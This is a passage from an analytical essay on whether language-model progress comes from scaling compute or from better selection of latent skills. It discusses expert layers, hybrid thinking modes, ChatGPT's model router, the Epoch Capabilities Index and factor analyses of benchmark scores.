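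Neither simple account easily explains these results. A model that knows both operations but cannot chain them has a problem with control, as the mode view would predict. But choosing one behaviour at the right moment would not solve this, because the model has to carry an intermediate result from one operation to the next. In *Select and Improve*, examples and further training supplied that ability without a separate controller.

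### Where a rare skill ends and a new one begins

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between expanding a model's capability and improving its efficiency. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both can solve the problem but the trained model does so more often.

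The first definition, read strictly, almost rules out expansion. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit, even the proof of a theorem it knows nothing about. Yue's team makes a similar point about choosing tokens completely at random, and therefore uses practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

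Any such number is partly arbitrary. A base model with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would solve a problem within 1,024 attempts about 0.1% of the time. If training raised the chance per attempt to 50%, researchers would say the model had learned something new, even though the base model could already have produced the solution. If they could run ten million attempts, they would call the same improvement a gain in efficiency. For someone who wants the problem solved, the model gained the ability in training either way.

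### Reinforcement learning as a form of scaling

Supporters of the mode view can claim that a large part of what reinforcement learning adds in mathematics is better selection among existing skills. Steering recovered most of the gain in models trained only with reinforcement learning, a single opening word recovered a third of it in another model, and base models often solved the same problems when given enough attempts. The claim does not extend to distilled models, and it is doubtful for models like QwQ, whose developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

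Supporters of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning is itself scaling. The models learned when to use their abilities through more training compute, and accuracy improves fairly predictably with that compute. This argument supports scaling the whole training pipeline, but it offers little support for scaling text training alone, because the base models had already learned from enormous amounts of text and still seldom used these abilities when asked directly.

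The distillation results are also compatible with a role for scale. The distilled students learned from R1, a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained largely by reinforcement learning. The behaviours that were new to the students may already have been present in R1's base model. Venhoff's team tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so their study can't confirm this or rule it out.

The controller claim gets the least support. In the experiments by Venhoff's team, the signal for when to use each behaviour came from inside a reasoning model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had learned that timing through ordinary reinforcement learning. When the model runs on its own, it needs no outside program to control when it checks a result or breaks a problem into parts. The open question for the controller claim is whether timing learned this way carries over to other subjects. Venhoff's team could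 not test that well because the behaviours they found were mostly mathematical.

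## Whether switching has to be designed

A reasoning model can learn when to check its work, but engineers also build switches by hand. Such switches would support the controller claim if they let a system do things that training alone could not achieve. They would do little for it if they only made the system cheaper to run. Switching can happen in at least four places:

| Place | What makes the choice | What it chooses between | How often |
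|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | The network's own activity | Groups of neurons that became specialised in training | Continuously |
| Expert layer | A small learned router | Blocks of parameters | For every token, in every such layer |
| Hybrid thinking model | The user, the surrounding software or the model | Answering at once or reasoning first | Usually once per reply |
| Model router | A separate program | Whole models | Usually once per request |

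### Specialisation that nobody designed

Neuroscientists train small artificial networks to study how one circuit can perform many tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks, in which the activity at each moment feeds into the next, on 15 tasks. In one task, the network had to hold a direction in memory during a delay and then respond in that direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input, called the rule, indicated the current task.

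Driscoll and colleagues built on work by Yang and colleagues, who had trained a single network on 20 related tasks. Its units formed clusters, and disabling one cluster harmed only the tasks that needed a particular computation. Driscoll and colleagues explain these clusters by "dynamical motifs", recurring patterns of activity that each carry out one computation. When the network had to remember a direction, for example, its activity settled at one point on a ring of stable states, and several tasks used the same ring. The rule input, which indicated the task, moved the activity to a suitable starting point, and the network's ordinary dynamics then carried out the task without a separate component to do the switching.

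Nothing in the training rewarded this arrangement, and every unit could connect to every other. Networks nearly ten times as large also reused motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the reuse. The researchers think the motifs reflect parts that the tasks share, such as remembering and reversing. A network trained on tasks with less in common might not develop them.

The motifs also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained a network on every task except one, which required it to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite direction. They then froze the rest of the network and trained only the rule input for the missing task, much as prompt tuning adjusts a prompt without changing the model. The network learned the task quickly. Earlier training on just two tasks, one with reversal and one with memory, worked about as well as training on all the others. Networks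 that had never been trained on reversal learned more slowly and less reliably.

This is good evidence for part of the mode view, since changing a single input let a network combine old abilities into a new one. But the abilities came from ordinary training, and the researchers gave the network a label telling it which task to do. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* tested how much such a label matters in 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. After training, the label was largely redundant for four of the tasks because the networks handled them in much the same way. It was still critical for the fifth, which had a different temporal structure and needed working memory.

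Large language models also develop specialised neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters and no built-in modules. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's importance:

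importance = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer depends on that neuron. So a neuron scores highly if it both responds to the difference between the problems and affects the answer.

The researchers compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of them on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. To check that the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those from the alternative problem. Accuracy on other tasks fell by 25.9 percentage points in the same domain and by 2.5 points in different domains. Interfering with language neurons produced grammatical errors but left most of the reasoning intact, while interfering with physical-reasoning neurons produced well-formed sentences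 with wrong conclusions.

Social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects, so the domains might differ only in vocabulary. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. That second separation seems to depend on being able to do the tasks. It is also far from complete, because two tasks in the same domain still had mostly different top neurons.

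The networks in both studies became specialised through ordinary training, which counts against the idea that engineers have to build the modules. The language-model study does not show how a model selects the right neurons or whether it would do so reliably for an unfamiliar problem.

### Expert layers

Many large language models contain a designed switch called a mixture-of-experts layer. It replaces one large block of the network with many smaller blocks, or experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the standard formula:

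y = Σ g_i(x) E_i(x)

Here x is the vector for one token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i(x) is the weight on that expert, and y is the layer's output. The router gives every expert a score. It keeps the few with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights, and sets all the other weights to zero. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps two. A common way of turning scores into weights gives about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The layer doesn't run the other two experts, which saves computation.

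Engineers design the layer and fix how many experts it uses, but training determines what each expert does and when the router selects it. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%, with about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active at a time.

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects such as law or biology, and some have found that routing mostly follows individual words or grammar. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts on which each had the most effect. Some descriptions covered broad categories, such as patents and legal citations, but most were narrow. One expert completed the endings of chemical names, and another closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One in Qwen3 responded to the administrative geography of Iran.

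To test the descriptions, the researchers picked 30 experts in a small model and wrote new sentences that should activate each one. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. The router usually did not select it on sentences written for other experts. The descriptions therefore predict some of the model's behaviour, though the test covered only 30 experts in one small model.

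It is not surprising that experts rarely match tasks that people would recognise. The router's only input is one token's vector at one layer, and it is trained to improve predictions, not to separate subjects such as law and biology. In a model with 40 expert layers, a 500-token answer involves 20,000 separate routing choices. A single task, such as translating a contract, passes through many experts for grammar, word endings and legal phrases.

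Both sides of the disagreement may be partly right. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. They took texts from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and programming, and selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for each. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Neurons important to only one domain were spread unevenly across many experts. On average, 13–23% of a model's experts held 66–83% of them. A typical expert is therefore used for several subjects, but more for some than for others.

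Zhou and colleagues also found that a model uses partly different neurons for different response formats. Within the same subject area or language, multiple-choice questions and free writing shared only about 35% of the important neurons, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format. This division by format is close to what the mode view means by a mode. The difference is spread across many experts, so the router does not simply turn on a multiple-choice expert.

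Herbst and colleagues write that developers adopt expert layers mainly for efficiency. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) allows a rough check, because it gives scores for base models with and without these layers:

| Base model | Total parameters | Active per token | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no experts | 14 billion | 14 billion | 61.0% | 62.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, experts | 30 billion | 3 billion | 61.5% | 59.0% | 43.9% |
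| Qwen3-32B, no experts | 32 billion | 32 billion | 65.5% | 61.6% | 49.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the model with experts did about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model while using roughly a fifth as many parameters for each token. On all 15 tests in the report, it did worse than the 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the same total size but uses all its parameters for every token. At a given size, then, the switch greatly reduced the computation needed to run this model but did not improve its results.

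Developers can use that saving to build a larger model. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. It beat the 32-billion-parameter model on 13 of the 15 tests, with less computation per token. Expert layers can therefore raise the best performance possible on a given budget, but they do it by making larger models practical. Unlike the separate specialist models in Drexler's argument, the experts all train together on the same text and share the rest of the network.

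### One model with two modes

Switching between answering immediately and reasoning first is closer to what people usually mean by changing modes. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single model that could do either. The company argued that reasoning should be part of the main model, since people use one brain for both quick answers and careful thought. Users turned on the longer reasoning themselves, and developers could limit how many tokens it used.

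Alibaba took a similar approach with Qwen3 two months later. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of post-training for the largest models. In the first, the models imitated long solutions to problems with checkable answers. The team had removed any problem that an older model could solve without step-by-step reasoning, so the new models practised thinking where it was likely to help. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 hard problems. The third mixed examples with and without reasoning, so the models learned to follow a user's instruction to think or not. The fourth was more general reinforcement learning. The smaller models learned both modes by distillation from the larger ones, which took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

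The switch is simple. A Qwen3 model writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives its answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning thinking off makes the software insert an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply. The model has learned to answer directly after an empty section. In the earlier formula for selection and skill, the empty section changes the prompt x and therefore the probability of each mode, p(m|x).

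The effect can be very large. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports these scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| GPQA | 44.9% | 63.1% |
| MATH | 81.4% | 93.8% |

The parameters are identical, so the model in the first row is failing at problems it can solve. But thinking also adds computation, so the gain does not come from better selection alone.

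Switching on thinking matters much less on easier material. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B got 96.1% of 2,417 examples exactly right without thinking and 97.6% with it. The researchers used the non-thinking mode for their main experiments because the gain did not justify the extra time and computation.

*Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. Turning on thinking did not improve accuracy and often reduced it, though the models got slightly more answers partly right. Further training on this narrow task removed the models' learned habit of reasoning, so they no longer reasoned at all, even with thinking turned on.

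### What merging the modes cost

Alibaba gave up on merging the two modes less than three months after Qwen3 came out. In an announcement that ActuIA dates to 21 July 2025, the Qwen team wrote that it had talked to users and would now train two separate models, one for direct answers and one for thinking, "so we can get the best quality possible", as VentureBeat quotes it. Qwen's documentation also mentions further research but does not describe it.

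The team's own results offer slight evidence that merging the modes weakened the model. In thinking mode, scores on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell during the last two stages of training. One stage merged the modes and the other was general reinforcement learning, so merging may not have caused the whole decline. Training a model on a wider range of tasks can weaken it in mathematics and programming even if it has only one mode.

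An outside comparison points in the same direction. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested models on office-style tasks that require software tools. With thinking off, the original 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5-72B, an older and smaller model. The separate version released in July, which only answers directly, ranked first overall. The July version also had newer training, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the gain came from separating the modes.

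To measure how much quality is lost by merging, a laboratory would have to train three models from the same checkpoint with the same data and compute: one for thinking, one for direct answers and one for both. The existing evidence suggests that merging reduced Qwen3's quality, but it doesn't show how large the loss was or that it is unavoidable.

Separating the models also has a drawback, since someone must now choose between them. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) asked the new thinking model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he gives to many models. It reasoned carefully about where each part should go, then drew something worse than its non-thinking counterpart had. This is only one drawing, but it illustrates how a user who always picks the thinking model will sometimes get a slower and worse answer, and may not be able to tell in advance when that will happen.

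### Learning when to think

Developers can train the model to make this choice. The simplest way is to subtract a charge for length from the reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking adds 5,000 tokens and λ is 0.00002. The added penalty is then 0.1, so thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. By the averages above, it would be worthwhile on both AIME tests and on GPQA, just worthwhile on MATH, and not worthwhile on the examples that Qwen3-32B already got right nearly every time. A trained model can do better than these averages by judging each problem separately.

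Systems already use versions of this idea. Meta trained Muse Spark with a length penalty so that it would reason more briefly, and the agent in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* learns to choose between two kinds of reasoning at every turn. In both, people define the options and decide how heavily to penalise computation, while the model learns through training which option suits which problem. The choice is hardest at the start, because a problem that looks easy may prove hard once the model begins reasoning. A model that can extend or shorten its reasoning partway through therefore has more information than one that must decide before it begins.

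Switching between thinking and answering at once can raise the best possible score only if answering at once solves some problems that thinking gets wrong. Suppose thinking solves 80 problems out of 100 and answering at once solves 30. If all 30 are among the 80, a perfect switch still solves 80, and its only benefit is using less computation on those 30. If thinking gets five of the 30 wrong, a perfect switch would solve 85. The tumour diagnoses suggest that such problems exist. But 85 is probably too optimistic, because some of the five may be lucky answers that no switch could predict.

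On hard mathematics, where thinking helps a lot, a switch would almost certainly help mainly by reducing computation. On mixed work, it may also improve accuracy, because long reasoning sometimes leads a model away from a good first answer.

### The router in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it used a separate router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The choice depended on how complex the request looked, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI continued to train the router on signals such as users changing models by hand.

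The router broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the failure had lasted part of the day and had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. OpenAI had also removed the menu of older models, so many users could not easily work around the problem. Within days it let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking settings, and it restored an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users.

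The reasoning model had not become worse that day, but people judged GPT-5 by the answers they received, and poor selection between models hid what the system could do. This is perhaps the clearest public example of the failure that the mode view describes, although it happened between two models rather than within one.

The router did not raise the limit of what GPT-5 could do, since anyone who always used the reasoning model already had its best answers on hard problems. But most people had not been choosing reasoning models. Altman said that the share of users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. Automatic selection probably improved the answers those users got. It also made the service more expensive to run than if everyone had stayed with the fast model, so a router does not always save computation. In December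 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic routing on its free and cheapest paid plans, and people on those plans then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves.

A router also has less information than the models it chooses between, because it has to assess a request before either model has worked on it. A short question, such as whether a certain number is prime, may need much more work than a long request to tidy up an email. A single model can detect the difficulty as it works. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine the two kinds of answering in one model.

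Systems in 2026 still mix designed switches with learned ones. Muse Spark offers users named modes, and developers set the reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra by hand. Expert layers combine a fixed design with learned routing. People still design mostly the options and the limit on computation, while training increasingly determines what happens within them. A company has good reason to keep control of the limit even if its model becomes excellent at selecting when to reason, because a question alone does not show how much the answer is worth to the person who asked.

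## What the record since 2023 shows about compute and capability

If scale drives progress, models should improve as their training compute grows, and a model trained with less compute than its predecessor should not be much better. If selection is the bottleneck, changes after pre-training that use little compute should bring large gains while training compute stays about the same. The record since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 doesn't clearly distinguish between these predictions, because companies increased compute, gathered better data, changed post-training and improved their harnesses at the same time, and rarely publish enough to show which change had which effect. A few comparisons come closer to a fair test.

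### The compute behind the largest models

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Up to GPT-4, each main GPT release used roughly a hundred times more compute than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step at 10^27 FLOP, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4.

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. The same month xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

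GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of rising training compute. Epoch AI believes its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI had focused on post-training. The total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the public figures for the closed frontier models of 2026 are informal guesses.

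### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare models over several years, Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. A common form of it is:

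expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With an illustrative a of 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score 88%. The scale has no natural unit, so the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses no information about time or compute, so the upward trend is not built into it.

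The table combines the compute estimates above with scores from Epoch AI. The score for GPT-6 Astra is from a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Scores can differ by up to a point between editions, and other editions list 125.8 for GPT-4 and 167 for Astra.

| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 10^25 FLOP | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About ten times GPT-4's | 137.6 |
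| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | No reliable estimate | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No reliable estimate | 166 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, training compute rose tenfold and the index rose 11.4 points in about two years. The index rose another 12.4 points in less than six months with GPT-5, whose final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. The size of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to which of two frontier models is better.

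Evidence from Meta's Llama 3 models suggests that pre-training was still working. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the methods behind them had little time to improve. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used the relation between these models' compute and benchmark scores to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 did about that well or slightly better. The problem for OpenAI was that others had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic and saw this as a disaster.

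The index shows the same benefit from size within a single family, where little else changes between models. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models on one day in September 2024. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scores 102, and each larger one scores higher, up to 119 for the 32-billion-parameter version. If Alibaba trained them all on about the same amount of text, that 17-point gain took about 21 times as much compute.

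### Faster progress after April 2024

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. In its later analysis, which separates models by type, the best score rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The estimated change in pace came five months before that, so reasoning models may not be its only cause, though a date estimated from so few models is imprecise.

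Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later scores. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, the METR time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Across the three measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

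The fourth measure, a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may have been slower.

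The faster progress fits the prediction that changes after pre-training bring large gains, but it doesn't show that better selection caused those gains. Within the same few months, developers also began spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, which are both forms of full-pipeline scaling.

The size of the change also depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the ECI scale would make progress look faster still, but it would keep the models in the same order. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the ratio of 14 to 6 does.

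### Gains at almost fixed training compute

DeepSeek's models provide the closest thing to a test of the selection prediction. DeepSeek released the base model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on the same base, 25 days later. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. Frontier models without reasoning training would have taken just over a year to gain those 6.6 points. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much compute as pre-training, so R1's additional training probably took relatively little compute too.

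By a rough calculation, the same 6.6-point gain might have taken about four times the pre-training compute, or about 28 times, depending on which models are compared. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 with ten times the compute, which gives the lower figure, though some of that gain must have come from two years of better methods. The higher figure comes from Llama 3.1, whose 405-billion-parameter version scored 3.5 points more than the 70-billion version with about 5.8 times the compute. Neither rate need apply to DeepSeek's model, but both imply an increase far above 4%.

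R1 also writes much longer answers than V3, so its gain requires more computation per answer. But extra computation per answer seems to help less once a model already reasons. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models that use more computation on each answer. In five pairs from o3 to GPT-5.5, the Pro version scores between 0.3 and 3 points higher than the ordinary one, and the margins of error overlap.

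This is strong evidence that changes that need little compute can unlock a great deal. It is unclear how much of the 6.6 points came from selection, because R1's training combined reinforcement learning with imitation, and the steering experiments recovered little of the gain in a model trained both ways.

### What counts as a better method

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from over 200 language-model results that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the middle estimate, a year of better methods improved text prediction as much as using 2.8 times the compute would have, and the interval puts that figure between 1.8 and 5.3.

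That range is too wide to show whether scale or method contributed more. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods add a factor of 2.8, the combined effect is equivalent to a 14-fold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 39% of that increase, with a range of 27% to 51% across the interval. These figures cover pre-training, so they exclude any gains from later reasoning training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates the rate of improvement in methods from benchmark scores, and reports results consistent with earlier work.

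Comparing individual models suggests how much less training compute a given level of capability now needs. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, uses only about 3 billion parameters per token and almost certainly took a small fraction of GPT-4.5's training compute. It scores 145, more than seven points above GPT-4.5. But Alibaba trained its earlier small models by distillation from larger ones. If it did so again, part of the reduction depended on compute already used to train a larger model.

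Laboratories also use compute to search for better methods. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A laboratory with ten times the chips can try more ideas and test them on larger models. When an idea works, it is counted as an algorithmic gain, although the laboratory might never have found it with less hardware. Some methods also save much more compute in large models than in small ones, so their value depends on the size of the model.

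A supporter of general-method scaling can reasonably count all of this as scaling, and then total spending on compute is more relevant than the size of any one run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money also pays for serving customers, so these totals don't show how much of it made the models better.

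### Whether one factor still explains the scores

If models are becoming more capable in general, one that does well on one test should do well on the others, but if their developers are creating specialists, scores on different tests should start to become less correlated. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked for this change in the results of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies a method that psychologists have used for over a century to study human intelligence.

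The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first component. If a model that beats another on one test always beats it by a similar margin on the others, the first component captures almost all of the variation. If many models took four unrelated tests, it would capture about 25%. In human test scores, it typically captures 40–60%.

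More than half of the table of scores was empty, because companies do not report every test for every model. Krakauer therefore concentrated on small sets of tests with complete results. For four of them, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics and programming, the common factor first became stronger and then weaker:

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the common factor |
|---|---|---|
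| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

He interprets the fall as a sign that developers were no longer all building models the same way. From 2024, some added expert layers, others trained models to reason at length, and several tuned them for programming and tool use.

The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer checked his larger groups by shuffling the scores on each test at random, which destroys any real relation between them. In the group of seven models, one shuffle in 20 still produced a common factor of 64% or more, and this would happen more often with four models. He acknowledges that the two-factor pattern in the last period is only descriptive, and no second factor passed the shuffling test in any group large enough to test.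 When he added models one at a time and analysed them all together, the common factor never fell below 90% on the four tests.

His better evidence comes from five tests, on which the common factor fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Specialisation could explain this, but so could saturated tests. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, and as scores approach 100%, the differences between models shrink and more of what remains is due to noise, such as faulty questions and small differences in how a company ran the test.

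Suppose four tests measure exactly the same ability, and noise adds a typical error of two points to each score. If the models' true scores typically differ from the average by ten points, any two tests have a correlation of 0.96 and the common factor explains 97% of the variation. If the true scores typically differ from the average by only three points, the correlation drops to 0.69 and the common factor explains 77%, even though no model has specialised. The earlier of the two periods lasted twice as long and mixed weak models, such as Llama 2, with GPT-4, which would have widened the spread of scores.

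After Krakauer removed the common factor, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He argues that improvement in one area comes at the expense of another, but removing the factor would produce nearly the same average by itself. When five tests contribute about equally to the common factor, removing it leaves scores that must roughly cancel out for every model, and the average correlation between such scores is about −0.25. The individual pairs of tests are more informative than the average. Scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions still rose and fell together, as did scores on school arithmetic and programming. This suggests two groups of related skills beneath the common factor, though the data cover only 19 models.

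He also removed the general upward trend, since later models are better at everything. The common factor then explained 77% of the variation on the five tests, down from 90%. Larger samples give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found 65.6% on 12 tests, but one factor alone did not fit their data well, so they had to add a narrower one.

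*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found nearly the opposite. It extracted eight factors, and the best models on seven of them had only 7 to 13 billion parameters and training that closely matched the skill. Part of the contrast comes from the method, which spreads any shared ability across several narrower factors. The sample also had few models with 70 billion parameters or more. The result is still good evidence that the right training can let a small model beat a much larger one on a particular skill.

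Frontier models also differ in this way. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on the software-engineering version, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. These gaps are small compared with the 40-point gap between Astra and GPT-4.

A strong common factor could have several causes, because more compute, better data or a better choice of when to reason could each raise every score at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. In another analysis it describes, the most important factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, or about half the variation. Size matters a good deal on either figure, but much of the difference between models comes from something else.

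### What the dispute changes in forecasts

The simplest forecast assumes that scores will keep rising at the same steady rate. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the best reasoning models up to June 2026 and forecasts an ECI of 170 for the next leading model at the start of January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. The trend line gave 165.3 for early September, and Astra scored 166. That is one successful prediction over three months, and a change to the index's statistical method in November will make later scores harder to compare.

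Someone who thinks models have abilities they seldom use should expect sudden gains as well. The table starts from the January forecast and shows when the index would rise another 20 points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

| Assumption | Date of the next 20 points |
|---|---|
| The trend of 14 points a year continues | Mid-2028 |
| It continues, with one more jump like that of September 2024 | Early 2028 |
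| Progress returns to 6 points a year | Spring 2030 |

A jump of that size brings the date forward by only about four months. The speed of progress after the jump affects the date more, so the date depends heavily on whether reasoning training was a single gain or started a process that can continue.

Forecasts based on compute depend on how long companies can keep buying more of it. Epoch AI extends the trend in notable models to predict that about 30 will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It also warns that the top laboratories could hold a much larger share of the world's AI chips within a few years, and that their compute could then grow little faster than chip production. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years,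 compared with less than a year and a half at fivefold annual growth.

AI systems that help with research could speed up the discovery of better methods, so capability could keep rising even while growth in compute slows. A forecast based on compute alone would then give dates that are too late. METR judged in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, as Globaia reports, though METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

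If AGI needs a method nobody has found, none of these curves gives a date for it. For that case, Alexander estimated a median wait of 9 to 16 years, which he considered an upper bound. A forecaster with this view can accept every point on the ECI line and still expect AGI later, because no score on the index marks its arrival. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on work tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then led the index.
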